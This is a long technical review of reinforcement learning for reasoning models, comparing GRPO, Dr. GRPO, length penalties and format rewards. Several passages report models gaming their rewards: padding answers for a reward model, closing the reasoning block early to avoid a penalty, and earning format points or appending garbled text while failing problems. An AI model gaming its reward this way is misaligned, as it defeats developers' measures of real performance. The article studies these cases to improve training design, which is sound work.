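The second division changes how much each question counts, but it can't favour long responses over short ones because it scales every response in a group by the same factor. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when *p* is 50% and approaches zero as *p* nears 0 or 100%. Dividing by a small number magnifies the update, so questions that the model almost always or almost never solves get extra weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias.

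In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that, with large groups, GRPO weights an improvement in *p*, the probability of solving a question, by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 for a question solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time. GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whereas Dr. GRPO maximises the average of *p*.

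The extra weight is only relative. In Bay and Yearick's simplest model, where a single parameter controls each question's success rate, the update for a question solved 5% of the time is still smaller than for one solved half the time, at about 44% of the size with the division and 19% without it.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on real questions using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. The difference shrinks with small groups because many of the groups for these problems contain only correct or only incorrect responses, and such groups contribute nothing to the update. In a simulation with eight responses per question, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

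There are also arguments for dividing by the standard deviation. Interconnects credits one to Costa Huang, a colleague of the article's author. When a model fails nine times and succeeds once, that success may be the most useful answer in the batch, and removing the standard deviation reduces its weight. Bay and Yearick's simulation supports this point. The quarter of questions that began as the hardest reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. However, the simulation involved no language model, and each question had its own adjustable success rate. Some of GRPO's lead may also come from larger steps overall, because dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles every advantage. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division for a different reason, which is that it adapts the step size to each question.

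Dividing by the standard deviation could affect average length indirectly, since very hard questions tend to produce long responses. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by length, so a difference in response length between it and GRPO may not come entirely from the division by length.

### Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with each algorithm on questions from the MATH training set, using the template with thinking and answer tags and rewarding only correctness. They tracked the models' accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

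Responses initially grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, while under Dr. GRPO their length levelled off. On the benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Interconnects considers the lack of a gain in final accuracy the paper's main weakness. However, the similar accuracy makes the result about length more convincing, because it suggests that the extra tokens under GRPO did little to help the model answer correctly.

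The early growth of responses under Dr. GRPO also supports the view that a correctness reward is enough to lengthen them. Liu and colleagues don't deny this, since they say that the growth "may also be attributed" to the bias and that the bias confounds it. Their claim therefore concerns the growth that continues when accuracy has nearly stopped improving.

They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, whose base model is weak at mathematics. They used the base model, a published version with further pretraining on the mathematical text collection FineMath, and a copy of that version which they had trained further on questions joined to their answers. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks before and after training with Dr. GRPO.

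| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With FineMath pretraining | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With FineMath, then questions joined to answers | 0.1 | 20.7 |

Reinforcement learning was much more effective on the models that had seen more mathematics. When Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with ordinary GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, much as they had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO, which changes the loss, largely avoided the increase in length. The joint rise is therefore unreliable evidence that long reasoning emerges in Llama too once it has learned enough mathematics, though an observer who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that it does.

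Both comparisons use small models. Liu and colleagues also report some figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the large model that started the debate, and these fit their account less well. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and measured the responses in characters.

| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

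Correct and wrong responses both grew about eightfold from the base model to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Dividing the loss by response length favours short correct responses, so it can't directly explain why correct responses grew as much as wrong ones, although a habit of writing more could have spread from wrong responses to correct ones. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-R1-Zero fails on fewer and probably harder questions than its base model, and the averages leave out truncated responses. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's training code divided by length at all. Even so, the growth in correct responses suggests that something besides the loss contributed to the increase in length.

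Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7B model, Oat-Zero-7B, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 27 hours on eight A100 processors. With responses limited to 3,000 tokens, it solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions (43.3%) and averaged 51.4 on the five benchmarks. In the same evaluation, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B averaged 43.0 with a 3,000-token limit and 45.9 with an 8,000-token limit. These scores show that a model can do well on competition questions without very long responses, but they don't measure the benefit of Dr. GRPO, because the models differ in more than the loss.

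### The same division in PPO code

Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, and its published formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but Liu and colleagues report that its code does. They examined five public implementations of PPO: the general-purpose libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl, and the code of Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zero. All five divide by response length because they average the loss over the tokens of each response, a practice older than GRPO.

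Liu and colleagues suspect that averaging the loss over tokens came from pretraining. Developers pack pretraining text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides every loss by the same constant and only makes the numbers easier to handle. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so averaging gives different weights to tokens in responses of different lengths.

Whether the division counts as an error depends partly on the starting formula, since *DeepSeekMath* includes it when writing PPO. Interconnects calls the criticism too simple and says that per-response averaging was standard practice. Before reasoning models, developers cared about the reward and paid little attention to how length changed during training. According to the article, the practice also helps when the loss includes a KL penalty, because one very unusual token can produce a huge value,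 and averaging within each response keeps that value from affecting every token in the batch.

The audit weakens Open-Reasoner-Zero as evidence that a correctness reward alone lengthens responses, because the loss in its code was not length-neutral. The audit can't show how much difference the division made, which would take a second run without it. It weakens the evidence from SimpleRL-Zoo less, because the audited code belongs to SimpleRL-Zero, an earlier project by the same team, and SimpleRL-Zoo's formula weights all the tokens in a group equally.

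### Evidence from training on wrong responses

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues described the same bias in *RL in Name Only?* (May 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. During training, correct responses stayed roughly the same length. Wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially, and they account for most of the growth in average length.

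The division should produce this pattern, but the pattern has another possible cause. As the model improves, the puzzles it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may need longer attempts. Wrong responses could then grow longer on average even if the model wrote no more on any given puzzle. This objection applies less to the Qwen comparison by Liu and colleagues, because the two models had similar accuracy but their wrong responses differed in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong responses were much longer than correct ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with per-response averaging.

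Samineni and colleagues also trained models with a simpler method, which samples responses from the current model, raises the probability of the correct ones and, in some versions, lowers the probability of the wrong ones. Length stayed about constant when they used only correct responses, but wrong responses grew much as they had under GRPO when they used both kinds. The growth therefore depended on lowering the probability of wrong responses. The experiment doesn't show that the division caused the growth, because it didn't change how the loss treats length.

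Avoiding the growth also meant a lower score for the 1.5B model on Countdown. It scored 53.6% when it learned only from correct responses, 65.9% when it learned from both correct and incorrect ones, and 71.4% with GRPO. The order reversed for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, which did best with correct responses alone, at 44.0% against 37.7% for GRPO. Samineni and colleagues found no evidence that longer responses led to better reasoning, but these scores don't rule it out for the larger model.

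They also give a broader explanation than Liu and colleagues, blaming equal credit for every token in a response combined with scaling by length. The derivation of the policy gradient supports only the part about length, because the bias comes from dividing by it. Giving every token equal credit makes learning slow and noisy, since an update can penalise correct algebra along with an error, but the updates still point in the right direction on average.

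Training against wrong responses may also favour long output for other reasons. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models already fine-tuned on long reasoning, updating on only correct or only wrong responses. When the token limit was lowered from 32,768 to 8,192, the 7B model trained on wrong responses lost 3.9 points on AIME 2024, and the one trained on correct responses lost 1.3. The 1.5B models lost 5.3 and 3.8 points respectively. The models trained on wrong responses evidently relied more on long output. Mu and colleagues acknowledge GRPO's length bias but report that their findings are robust to it, so that bias may be only part of the reason.

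## The view that extra rewards and length controls are still needed

A correctness reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the response has 500 tokens or 5,000. If every response to a question is correct, all the advantages are zero, so training does not shorten them. Some developers conclude that a correctness reward may start the growth in length but can't be relied on to stop it, and that a usable model also needs other rewards or direct limits.

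*Ring-Zero*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Ant Group and three Chinese universities, makes the most detailed case for this view. The team applied zero RL to two base models, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters, and changed its length-control method during training.

### Ring-Zero's training stages

The team designed the first stage to lengthen responses, because base models tend to write short ones. They used a token-level loss, which gives every token equal weight, so a long correct response counts for more than a short one. The token limit started at 4k and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64k. Each response could earn one point for a correct answer and another if its reasoning and answer were inside the prescribed tags.

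This worked, but the responses became repetitive and sometimes circular. Their length also made training unstable. One program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Ring-Zero* reports that very long responses widened this difference until training was at risk of collapse.

The team therefore went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on shortened responses. To produce these, the team sampled several responses to each question from the first-stage model, kept the shortest correct one, and prompted the model to identify redundant passages for removal.

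In a second stage of reinforcement learning, which started from the fine-tuned model, the team switched to per-response averaging to keep length from growing again. Liu and colleagues blame this division by length for making wrong responses longer. In a third stage, the team sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, with limits of 4k, 16k and 64k tokens. Each level had its own system prompt, so users can choose how long the model should work.

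The table shows the trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), averaged over 64 attempts per question. The paper gives average token counts only for the third stage.

| Stage | AIME 2026 | HMMT | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 84.2 | 66.2 | |
| Fine-tuning on shortened responses | 88.1 | 71.2 | |
| Second stage | 92.5 | 78.1 | |
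| Third stage, low budget | 68.8 | 52.5 | 2,353 |
| Third stage, medium budget | 90.8 | 74.1 | 8,085 |
| Third stage, high budget | 91.4 | 78.4 | 20,817 |

AIME accuracy rose by 8.3 points between the first and second stages, and nearly half of that gain came from fine-tuning on shortened responses. The model evidently didn't need all the text it had learned to write. How much the length controls contributed is less clear, because the second stage also added more training and dropped the KL penalty. The paper reports no run that continued the first stage for as long as the second stage lasted.

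The finished model also used less than half as many tokens as four other recent models, averaging 6,368 on AIME questions that all five solved. Two of the four, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, score a few points higher on AIME 2026, so the shorter responses may come with some loss of accuracy.

The third stage also lowered the model's score, from 93.2 after the second stage to 91.4 at the high budget. Both scores relied on a technique for extending the context window. *Ring-Zero* attributes the drop partly to training on three budgets at once, since learning to answer briefly interfered with the model's longest responses.

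### Length inertia

The strongest argument for explicit control is that responses to questions the model could already answer kept growing throughout training. *Ring-Zero* calls this "length inertia."

The paper's explanation is that a token-level loss gives longer responses more credit, so the model learns that writing more is a safer way to accumulate reward. This can't be quite right, because each response gets a single reward, however many tokens it has. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to write more on hard questions, where it helps, and does the same on easy ones, where training doesn't favor shorter responses if every response in a group is correct.

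That is a gap in a correctness reward, and better answer checking wouldn't close it. But the finding doesn't show that every correctness-only run will have the problem. Length grew under a token-level loss, and in the team's comparison, per-response averaging kept it flat. The token limit also rose during the first stage, which gave responses more room to grow.

### Doubling the token limit

The team also trained the 104B model with limits of 16k and 32k tokens. Average responses were nearly twice as long under the higher limit, but the reward was only marginally higher. *Ring-Zero* concludes that the model uses whatever tokens it is allowed, and that it becomes wordier on all questions instead of saving the extra tokens for difficult ones.

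The result supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. We can't tell from two averages whether length grew equally on easy and hard questions. Average reward is also an imprecise measure of what the extra tokens achieved. The team estimates that 67.6% of mathematical problems can be solved within 4k tokens, so an improvement on the hardest ones would barely change the average.

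In the third-stage results, the high budget used more than twice as many tokens as the medium one on AIME 2026 and raised the score by 0.6 points. The gain was 4.3 points on the harder HMMT questions.

A higher limit may also have benefits that don't appear on questions like those used in training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models that could already reason on mathematics questions, using a range of token limits. Accuracy on new questions of the same kind stopped improving once the training limit passed 256 tokens, but accuracy on different kinds of questions kept rising with the limit. The pattern remained when all the models could write up to 4,096 tokens during testing, so it came from training, not the test limit. Those training limits are far below 16k, and the same may not hold at Ring-Zero's scale. Still, a comparison based on training reward alone could miss such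 gains.

### Does scale make hand-designed rules redundant?

*Ring-Zero* also concludes that scale makes "hand-crafted heuristics" redundant, which seems to favour the opposite view. The team had needed one such heuristic, a specially designed reward, to get structured working and self-checking from the 104B model, but the trillion-parameter model developed both by itself.

The recipe doesn't support this as a general claim. The reward included a format term at every stage. The team also chose the schedule of token limits, selected and trimmed the responses for fine-tuning, changed the loss between stages and set the three budgets. The paper calls its approach to length "a heuristic workaround" and says that a better method would optimise accuracy and efficiency in one objective.

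It is more plausible to claim only that the larger model may well have learned to number its steps and check its earlier work without a reward for either, since the format term rewards tags, not those habits. But the paper reports no trillion-parameter run without the format term. Its comparison of two format rules used the 104B model, and the looser rule let responses run on into garbled text.

The format reward probably contributes to one of the behaviours that the paper presents as spontaneous. Near its token limit, the model sometimes abandons its working and guesses, which the paper calls "context anxiety". If the guess has a 5% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.05 with a correctness reward alone, compared with 0 for a response that gets cut off. A point for format raises that average to 1.05, which greatly increases the reward for stopping in time, even when the guess is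 unlikely to be right.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Other rewards are most obviously needed outside mathematics. An essay or a piece of advice has no single reference answer for a checker to compare it with, so developers who want to train on such tasks have to use another judge, usually another model. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

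Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, tried to manage the problem with a length penalty. (They work at Tencent and are not the Zeng and Huang of SimpleRL-Zoo.) They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on a mixture of mathematics, science and everyday requests. Answers to the mathematics and science questions earned 1 if correct and −1 if not, while a reward model scored responses to the everyday requests from −5 to 5. All tasks had a format reward, but the length penalty applied only to the everyday requests.

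Without the penalty, the 8B model's final answers to everyday requests quickly grew longer, while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The reward model favoured long answers, and the model learned to produce them. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter. The comparison covers only length, so it doesn't show how much the penalty improved the quality of the responses.

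The penalty has two parts. One applies when the answer is over 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and the other when the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens. With the published settings, a response with 200 tokens of reasoning and a 1,500-token answer loses about 1.8 points. If the reasoning grows to 1,000 tokens, the loss falls to 0.75. The design encourages the model to reason before it answers, but padding the reasoning would reduce the penalty just as much.

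The penalty was not enough on its own. Even with the penalty, when Zeng and colleagues at Tencent trained the 8B model only on everyday requests, both reasoning and answers grew sharply longer after about 50 steps. They saw clear signs of reward hacking and stopped the run at around step 150. Lengths grew gradually only when the training data also included questions with checkable answers.

After 450 steps, the model trained on those questions alone did as well on reasoning tests as the model trained on the mixture, but it scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, compared with 84.8 for the other model. This is good evidence that correctness rewards don't cover everything a developer might want. It is weaker evidence about mathematics, where the team used no length penalty but gradually raised the token limit from 2,048 to 24,576 to keep responses from growing too long.

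Responses also grew longer in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained models on legal and financial tasks using a range of model-based judges. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on the legal tasks and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900, whichever judge was used. The paper did not test whether the extra text earned undeserved reward.

Responses can also get shorter during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward for the final answer reduced responses to almost nothing. Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning, without a length penalty, made them lengthen until training became unstable. Length stayed steady only with both the extra reward and the penalty. A supporter of correctness-only rewards could argue that the short responses were appropriate if they earned as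 much reward, but a developer who wants to see the model's reasoning can't rely on a correctness reward alone to produce it.

### Length penalties that improve accuracy

For mathematics, the most relevant test is in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without a length penalty. With the penalty, the reward was

$$R = c - \beta\,|o|\,\max\left(a,\ \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

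where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, |*o*| is the response length, *a* is the share of the group's *G* responses that are correct, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a group of 16, each token costs 15 times as much on a question that the model gets right 15 times as on one that it gets right once. The penalty is therefore strongest on easy questions, where length inertia wastes the most tokens.

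The best penalised model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the unpenalised model scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. This directly challenges the idea that response length settles at a useful level under a correctness reward.

The 24.7% figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths the researchers tried, on a test of only 30 questions. In the same comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been through post-training, the unpenalised model matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

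Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report gains from a different design, which multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|o|/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length, and α controls the strength. They trained a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long reasoning. After 800 steps, the model trained with their method scored 44.0 on AIME 2024 with 8,760 tokens per response, while the one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885. On MATH500, their model scored 1.5 points higher than the GRPO model with less than half as many tokens.

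### The case against adding terms

Those who prefer to reward correctness alone mainly object that a model can exploit an added reward term, and that the term can discourage the model from trying approaches that would have worked. Hu and colleagues raised the first objection, reporting that more complicated rewards had proved unnecessary in preliminary experiments and had left room for reward hacking.

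Li and colleagues, who favour length control, explain why the length penalty that most methods subtract from the task reward is easy to exploit. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, with lengths of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens. With a correctness reward alone, they have no effect on training. If the developer subtracts even a tiny amount per token, the rewards differ, and GRPO magnifies the difference when it divides by the standard deviation. The 200-token response gets an advantage of +1.03 and the 1,600-token one gets −1.59. These values are the same however small the penalty is, because its size cancels out in the division.

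Subtracting a length penalty from the correctness reward gives short wrong responses a higher score than long ones, so on questions the model can't solve, training teaches it only to give up sooner. In Li and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a penalty led to rapid shortening and lower task reward at every strength they tried. Multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor removes the incentive to shorten wrong responses, because they score zero at any length. When every response in a group is correct, multiplying still favours the shorter ones, whereas a reward for correctness alone scores them all the same.

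Penalizing length only in correct responses can still reduce accuracy. In the same comparison, one such method matched GRPO on AIME 2024 but scored 60.5 on MATH500, compared with GRPO's 87.2. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier questions.

Models also exploit how a penalty measures length. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) found that a model penalised only for tokens inside the reasoning block quickly learned to close the block early.

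The second objection concerns exploration. A format penalty can punish a correct solution for appearing in the wrong place, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that this was especially harmful to base models that followed instructions poorly. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found similar harm from a length penalty. They trained a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a right-or-wrong reward and a limit of about 16k tokens. When they added a penalty for responses that came within 4k tokens of the limit, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%.

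The penalty also reduced entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6. He et al. think that it pushed the model towards short responses before training had identified which approaches worked. Without the penalty, average length still fell from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 within 1,000 steps, and then stayed there.

That is a useful counterexample to length inertia, but the distilled model began with long responses that left plenty to cut, whereas a base model begins with short ones. He and colleagues also acknowledge that the same penalty had worked in another project, so its effect may depend on the rest of the training recipe.

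Developers sometimes accept a loss of accuracy to save tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the model with a length constraint and that performance improved when it removed the constraint. The constrained model still matched Kimi K2-Thinking, a competing model, while using far fewer tokens. A reward for correctness alone can't produce this trade-off, because it doesn't penalize longer responses.

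*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) encourages shorter responses without adding a length term to the reward. It has the model answer several questions in one response, for example three questions within 5,120 tokens. Using more tokens doesn't lower the score unless the model runs out, in which case any unanswered questions score zero. The paper reports that this works better than explicit length penalties and that the model's responses stay concise when it later answers one question at a time.

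The follow-up, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), explains the incentive. Suppose the reward is the share of three questions answered correctly. If extra work on the first question raises its chance of success by 6 percentage points, the expected reward rises by 0.02. But if that work leaves no room for a third answer that had a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward also drops by 0.20, for a net loss of 0.18. Training therefore favors cutting work that contributes little, while still rewarding extra reasoning that raises accuracy without displacing an answer. This remains a form of length control because the developer must choose the number of questions and the size of the budget, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

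## Whether a stable answer format needs its own reward

Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo trained without a format reward, while Ring-Zero kept one at every stage. They disagree partly because "format" covers several habits: putting the final answer where the checker looks for it, wrapping the reasoning and answer in the prescribed tags, and stopping after the answer. A model can do any of these without the others. For example, it might box the right answer but ignore the tags and then invent a new question, which gets only the placement of the answer right.

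### How a correctness reward teaches answer placement

Suppose two of four responses contain the right answer, but only one of them puts it inside the answer tags. A strict checker, which reads only the text between the tags, gives that response a reward of 1 and the other three 0. The rewarded response gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58, including the one with the right answer outside the tags. Training therefore makes the tags more common, even without a separate reward for using them. A lenient checker, which accepts the answer anywhere in the response, would give both correct responses the same reward and so wouldn't favour the tags.

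A strict checker can give a model a large incentive to use the answer tags. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and puts half of its answers in the tags, its average reward is about 0.2, assuming that correctness and tag use are independent. Using the tags every time would double the reward to 0.4 without any improvement in mathematics. But this gain is proportional to accuracy, so a model that never finds the right answer gains nothing by using the tags.

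Released models show signs of this learning. Lyu compared base models with their trained versions on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% contained a box before training and 58.3% after. Where neither model hit the token limit, the shares were 34.7% and 81.9%. Five of the six model pairs came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which rewarded only correctness. The base models already boxed nearly all their mathematics answers, so training seems to have extended that format to other subjects.

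*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) measured both strict accuracy, which counts only answers in the trained format, and lenient accuracy. After a short GRPO run on GSM8K, strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 percentage points and lenient accuracy by only 3, so most of the improvement that transferred was in format. Because the training rewarded that format, the result shows how quickly a model can learn a format but not whether the format needs a separate reward.

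### Open-Reasoner-Zero's template and checker

In Open-Reasoner-Zero's version of the template with thinking and answer tags, the text next to the question repeats that the answer must go inside the answer tags, and also mentions a box. The template ends with an opening thinking tag, so the model starts inside the thinking block and only has to close it and then write the answer block.

Hu and colleagues plotted the share of responses that followed this format during training. Even the base model produced well-formed responses with high probability, and the share rose rapidly in the early steps. They concluded that the format is easy to learn.

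"No separate format reward" would be more accurate than "no format reward." The reward formula gives no credit for layout alone, but a response without answer tags earns nothing from the strict checker, so the model still has an incentive to use them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that collected points for format while failing the problems. It recommends multiplying the format score by the correctness score instead of adding the two, so that format counts only when the answer is right. Open-Reasoner-Zero's strict checker has the same effect.

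However, the checker doesn't cover the whole layout. As Hu and colleagues describe it, a response can earn full reward without closing its reasoning tag, as long as the right answer is inside the answer tags. If the model learned to close the reasoning tag reliably, the template and the habit of closing one block before opening the next probably both helped. Hu and colleagues didn't vary the template or the checker, so their curve can't show how much each contributed.

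Liu and colleagues used a similar template with a lenient rule, which gave a reward of 1 to any response that contained the correct final answer. This would be a useful comparison if they had tracked how often the model used the tags, but they tracked accuracy and length instead.

### When the template prevents right answers

A correctness reward can teach a format only if the model sometimes answers correctly under the chosen template. Liu and colleagues measured how much the template alone affects accuracy before any reinforcement learning. The table shows the average scores of two Qwen base models on five mathematics benchmarks.

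| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen template, asking for a box | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Template with thinking and answer tags | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The 7B model could evidently solve many of these problems, but it scored close to zero when the template required tags. The same template made the Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer, so a template that helps one base model can sharply lower another's starting score.

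Reinforcement learning can restore the accuracy lost under the tag template. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with each of the two templates and with the bare question, using four sets of training questions. With a suitable question set, all three prompts led to an average score of about 40. That is about 32 points above the model's starting score with the tag template, but only about 7 above its starting score with the bare question. Much of the apparent improvement under the tag template was thus recovery of skill the model already had.

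The recovery depended on the training questions. With the tag template, narrow question sets led to a lower final score. With the Qwen template, which suited the model better, training on GSM8K gave the best result, although its grade-school problems are much easier than the test questions. Liu and colleagues infer that a model with a badly matched template has more to learn during reinforcement learning and so needs a broader set of questions.

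A weaker model may not recover at all. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, on GSM8K. Before training, the model's results depended almost entirely on the prompt.

| Prompt | Well-formed responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a request for a box | 17.4% | 0.23% |
| Tag template | 62.6% | 0.08% |
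| Tag template with three worked examples | 94.2% | 18.27% |

With the tag template alone, the model usually produced the tags but almost never put a right answer in them. Some responses repeated the question, and others contained fragments of web-page code. At that success rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no correct response, so the model would learn from only about 40 of the 6,400 groups sampled in a 200-step run. A format bonus would let it learn from the other groups too, but would only teach it to write the tags, which it already did in most responses.

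The three worked examples raised accuracy enough for training to work. Hou calculates that about 80% of groups would then contain both right and wrong responses if all questions were equally hard. The actual shares in the first batches of the two runs were 72% and 44%.

Hou also trained the model with the prompt that only asked for a boxed answer. At first, a batch of 256 responses contained fewer than one correct answer on average. In one run, the share of responses with a boxed answer still rose from 23% to 69%, and accuracy rose from zero to 8.9% in 80 steps. In a second run with a different random seed, accuracy reached only 1.3%. A correctness reward can teach a model where to put its answer even when almost none of its early responses are correct, but whether it does may depend on a few lucky responses early in training.

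A correctness reward also does not guarantee that a good format will last. In the two 200-step runs with worked examples, accuracy rose from 21–23% to 47–50%, while the share of well-formed responses fell from about 98% to 93%. Hou describes a checker that reads a box or the final line, so it might have accepted answers outside the tags, which could explain the decline. But before training, every correct response was also well-formed, which suggests that malformed ones earned nothing. If so, the share fell despite an incentive to keep the format.

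Hou's last relevant experiment rewarded only the tags. The share of well-formed responses rose from 94.2% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, compared with 44.4% when the reward checked the answer. Such a small improvement in formatting can't account for much of the rise in accuracy. A likelier explanation is that training made the model's output less random. On validation questions, the untrained model scored 42% when it always took the most likely token and 21% when it sampled at random.

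The effect of a format-only reward can be much larger in a different model. Lyu cites work by Shao and colleagues in which a reward just for producing a boxed answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. So a rise in score during training is weak evidence that a model has learned more than the format, especially if the template lowered its starting score.

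### Bonuses and penalties

A separate format reward can be a bonus or a penalty, and the two can have very different effects. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a bonus added to the accuracy score. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a penalty, giving a reward of −1 to responses that didn't follow the required format, such as putting the answer in a box.

The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group with one response of each kind. The bonus is one point, and the bonus column assumes that the checker can find an answer anywhere in the response.

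| Response | Lenient checker | Strict checker | Lenient checker with bonus | Penalty of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in format | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.51 |
| Correct, out of format | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, in format | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, out of format | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | −0.90 |

The penalty is seriously flawed because it encourages a wrong answer in a box and discourages a right answer outside one. The bonus and the strict checker each give those two responses equal rewards. The penalty doesn't, because its −1 replaces the mark for correctness. If the developers had subtracted a point from that mark instead, every reward would be one point lower than with the bonus, and the advantages would be the same.

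When SimpleRL-Zoo trained Llama-3.1-8B with the penalty, the model's responses grew rapidly early in training without becoming more accurate, and training then collapsed. The paper's explanation is that the model optimized for the format and never learned to answer correctly. This fits the table, since the penalty discourages many correct attempts when a model often fails to put its answer in the box.

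Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy fell later in training and its responses became much shorter. The penalty should rarely have applied to a model that already complied, but it may have caused the decline by making long attempts riskier. A response that reaches the token limit before boxing an answer scores −1, whereas a quick wrong guess in a box scores 0. With a correctness reward alone, both would score 0. SimpleRL-Zoo didn't test this explanation.

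The project also used a simpler prompt for four weaker models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It contained only the question and an invitation to think step by step, while the other models received a chat-style prompt that asked for a boxed answer. When the researchers tried the chat-style prompt on the weaker models, they produced large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. In the main runs, the researchers therefore neither asked these four models for a boxed answer nor added a reward for one.

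SimpleRL-Zoo's results are good evidence against a harsh penalty, particularly for a base model that follows instructions poorly, but much weaker evidence against a bonus like DeepSeek's, which the project didn't test. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which studies training with varied prompts, found that simple additive format rewards often performed best and that rewards with more complex conditions could reduce accuracy.

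That finding seems to contradict the advice in *What Broke & Why* to make format count only when the answer is right, but both may be correct for different models. Multiplying the format and correctness scores keeps a model from earning points for a well-formatted wrong answer, but it also leaves a very weak model with almost nothing to learn from. Adding a format bonus instead provides a signal even when every answer is wrong. The bonus helps most when poor formatting hides answers the model can already find, and least in a case like Hou's tag template, where the model produced the tags without the answers.

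### Stopping after the answer

A checker may ignore everything after the right answer. The reward then doesn't penalize the model for continuing, and GRPO reinforces any trailing nonsense along with the correct answer.

*Ring-Zero* compared two format rules on its 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule required only a pair of tags around the reasoning and allowed anything after them. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the team found the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. The stricter rule required reasoning tags, answer tags and then the special token that ends a response. The model stopped properly under this rule, and the team used it in all later training.

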